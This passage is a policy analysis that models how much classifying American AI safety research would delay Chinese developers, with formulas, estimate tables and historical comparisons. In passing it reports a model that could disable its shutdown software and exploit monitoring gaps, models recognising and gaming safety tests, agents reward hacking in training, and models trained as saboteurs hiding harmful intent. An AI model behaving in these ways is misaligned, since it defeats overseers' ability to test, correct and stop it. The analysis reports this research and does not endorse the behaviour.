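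Chinese organizations also run their own safety tests. DeepSeek commissioned an outside evaluation of one of its models, and Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) says the company could not revise or veto the findings. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese safety group found stronger controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier ones, though the model could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring. According to the newsletter Import AI, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models and got results much like those of Western researchers. If the United States classified its test results, China would lose information about American models but could keep testing its own.

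Some behaviours appear only once a model is capable enough. One is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which can make test results misleading. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from showing almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months. Even if American researchers had kept their earlier results secret, Chinese researchers would soon have seen the behaviour in their own models.

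DeepSeek has also studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026) describes a paper by the company's founder on agents that do this.

Chinese companies seem weaker in everyday practice. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, estimate that the main ones each have only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. They say two-thirds of the training tasks in one set released by Xiaomi leaked information through the software's change history. Finding such faults takes practice because new kinds keep appearing. CMLKevin and Sun plan to sell or supply such help, so they have some reason to stress the shortage, but they also teach employees of these companies and hear about the problems directly.

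### How the estimate works

The formula F = max(K, M) + A can turn this evidence into a rough estimate. F is the number of months from the American discovery of a safety method until a Chinese developer has it working in its own leading model. M is the number of months from the discovery until that developer has a model strong enough to test the method.

Suppose someone needs s months to rediscover the method once they have a suitable model, and a spy would deliver it after t months. The rediscovery could happen in China, or anywhere else if the finder publishes. For an idea that small models can test, M is zero because suitable models are already available. Under openness the rival would know the idea at once, so

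delay = min(s, t)

A drops out because the rival has to build the idea into its model either way.

For a method that needs a frontier model, the rival cannot start its search until month M, so it finds the method by itself at M + s. But it could not have used a published method before month M either. The delay is therefore

delay = min(s, t − M)

and it is zero if the spy delivers before the rival's model is ready.

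For tacit practice, the rival already has models to practise on and knows roughly what it needs to do, so when it finishes depends on how long it takes to train a skilled team. If training takes T months without outside help, and open papers and visits would cut that time by a fraction r, classification delays the rival by r × T months.

The low column of the next table contains values that make secrecy less effective, and the high column contains values that make it more effective.

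| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery, s | 1 month | 6 months | 24 months | Sparse autoencoders for the low value, character training for the high one; middle is judgement |
| Theft, t | 2 months | 12 months | 23 months | British bomb report and the principle of implosion reaching Moscow; middle is judgement |
| Wait for a suitable model, M | 8 months | 6 months | 4 months | Lags measured by CAISI and AISI in 2026 |
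| Training a team alone, T | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months | High value from Livermore's slow start; the rest is judgement |
| Time saved by openness, r | 14% | 20% | 30% | Gilli and Gilli's figures on the cost of copying fighters |

The middle value for rediscovery is close to two cases from outside safety research. DeepSeek took four months to follow OpenAI's first reasoning model, and academics took seven to come close to AlphaFold 2. In both cases everyone knew the result was possible, so a safety method whose existence stayed secret could take longer to find. The fighter figures measure money rather than time, so using them for r is also a matter of judgement.

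### Low, middle and high results

| What the government classifies | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea that small models can test | 1 month | 6 months | 23 months |
| Method that needs a frontier model | 0 months | 6 months | 19 months |
| Tacit practice | 2 months | 5 months | 11 months |

The low result assumes that every input turns out badly for secrecy, and the high result assumes that every input turns out well, so both are less likely than the middle results. The actual delay could still fall outside this range. IBM's attack on ciphers stayed out of print for 16 years, and a safety method that nobody thought to look for might also stay secret for much longer than 23 months.

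The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Input changed | Delay for a small-model idea | Delay for a frontier-model method |
|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery, from 1 to 24 months | 1 to 12 months | 1 to 6 months |
| Theft, from 2 to 23 months | 2 to 6 months | 0 to 6 months |
| Wait for a suitable model, from 8 to 4 months | No effect | 4 to 6 months |

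Rediscovery time matters most for ideas that small models can test. For methods that need a frontier model, theft matters about as much as rediscovery. Better security alone does not raise the delay above six months in either case, because by then the rival or somebody else has found the method. Slow rediscovery alone does not raise it above 12 months for small-model ideas or six months for frontier methods, because a spy delivers the method after a year. A government would need both better security and slow rediscovery to get a delay close to two years.

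For tacit practice, the delay depends slightly more on the time needed to train a team than on the share of that time openness would save. Varying the training time gives a delay of two to seven months, and varying the share gives three to seven months.

### AI researchers and stolen weights

AI systems already help with safety research. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used Anthropic's models to help write its code, and other AI tools to develop hypotheses, find earlier work and generate test questions. If such help cut the middle value for rediscovery from six months to three, the delay from classification would fall to three months for small-model ideas and frontier-model methods.

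AI help could also widen the gap between the countries, since the American companies have more computing power to run it. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought this effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. A wider gap would make secrecy about frontier-model methods less useful. If Chinese developers were 12 months behind, a spy who took 12 months would deliver the method just as they became able to use it, so classifying it would add no delay beyond the one caused by their weaker models.

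The estimate would not apply if someone stole a model's weights. Safety training changes the weights, so a thief who copied them would get a model that already behaved as its developer had trained it to. The thief would not learn how to train the next model the same way, and would not get the monitoring software or the tests without stealing those too.

The thief could also undo the training. Maiya and colleagues trained some models to be caring or funny, and used the same procedure to train others as saboteurs that hide harmful intentions behind helpful advice. These models were far smaller than a frontier model, but the experiment shows how much someone who has the weights can change. A careful thief would therefore get a classified method early, and the method would do little to restrain a careless thief.

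### A rival that does not want the method

The model assumes that the rival will use a safety method as soon as it can. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results out by the day of release, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately. But CMLKevin and Sun also say that project leaders prefer to put senior researchers on capabilities, and that people in the industry widely regard slower development as too costly.

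Classifying safety research would not delay a company that had decided against safety work, but it could affect a reluctant company much more than the estimate suggests. Such a company might spend 45 minutes training a model on a free dataset but not six months trying to rediscover how to make such a dataset, so if the research were classified, it might never use the method.

Chinese companies differ in how interested they are in safety. DeepSeek paid for an outside evaluation, and Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had a new safety department. A classification policy based on the least interested company would keep safety methods from the companies that wanted them.

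### Setting up the system

Classification also takes time to organise, and researchers would keep publishing until the rules took effect. Breit's committee gained control of American fission papers within weeks in 1940, but it dealt with one small field whose scientists were frightened by the war. Four governments negotiated through 1960 and into 1961 before all of them had classified new centrifuge work. A system covering AI companies, universities and foreign staff would more plausibly take one to two years, but this is a judgement because nobody has tried it.

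Suppose a government wants to protect the next two years of safety research and needs one year to set up the system. If researchers produce results at a steady rate, half of them will already be public when the rules begin. Delaying the other half by an average of six months gives an average delay of three months across all the research. If setup takes two years, none of that research is delayed. The government could issue temporary orders sooner, but would then have to decide what to classify before it had enough cleared experts to advise it.

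Work published before the system began would stay available. A Chinese developer could still use sparse autoencoders, Constitutional AI and the public descriptions of deliberative alignment, and would lack only later work.

### The cost to the classifying side

American researchers would also lose time. Earlier estimates of such losses are nearly two months for Anthropic's cryptography pause, six months for British radar (Lovell's estimate), and as much as a year for the war projects Wiener described. These estimates measure different kinds of loss, so applying them to AI safety is again a judgement, but they suggest low, middle and high values of two, six and 12 months.

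| What the government classifies | Change in the American lead, worst case | Middle | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea that small models can test | −11 months | 0 | +21 months |
| Method that needs a frontier model | −12 months | 0 | +17 months |
| Tacit practice | −10 months | −1 month | +9 months |

The worst case combines the shortest delay to the rival with the longest delay to the United States, and the best case does the opposite. With the middle values, classification delays both sides by about the same amount, so the United States gains nothing. It would also delay some safety improvements to American models by six months.

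Classification might do less harm if the government classified only a few results and let all the companies share them. It would do more harm if American companies lost outside help. The team that made the open version of deliberative alignment, for example, came from a university, Google and the Lawrence Livermore laboratory. Bricken and colleagues chose an autoencoder similar to one outsiders had already described. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds that security measures could drive scientists away from the more conscientious projects.

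The United States could also lose what it learns from China. American researchers can currently read dozens of Chinese safety papers a month without stealing or rediscovering the findings. Maxwell (2026), in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*, reports that a delegation from Concordia AI briefed OpenAI staff in San Francisco in October. Under classification, Concordia could still give such a briefing, but OpenAI's staff could say much less in return, and the visits might stop. China also introduced new AI export controls that autumn and might use them to retaliate.
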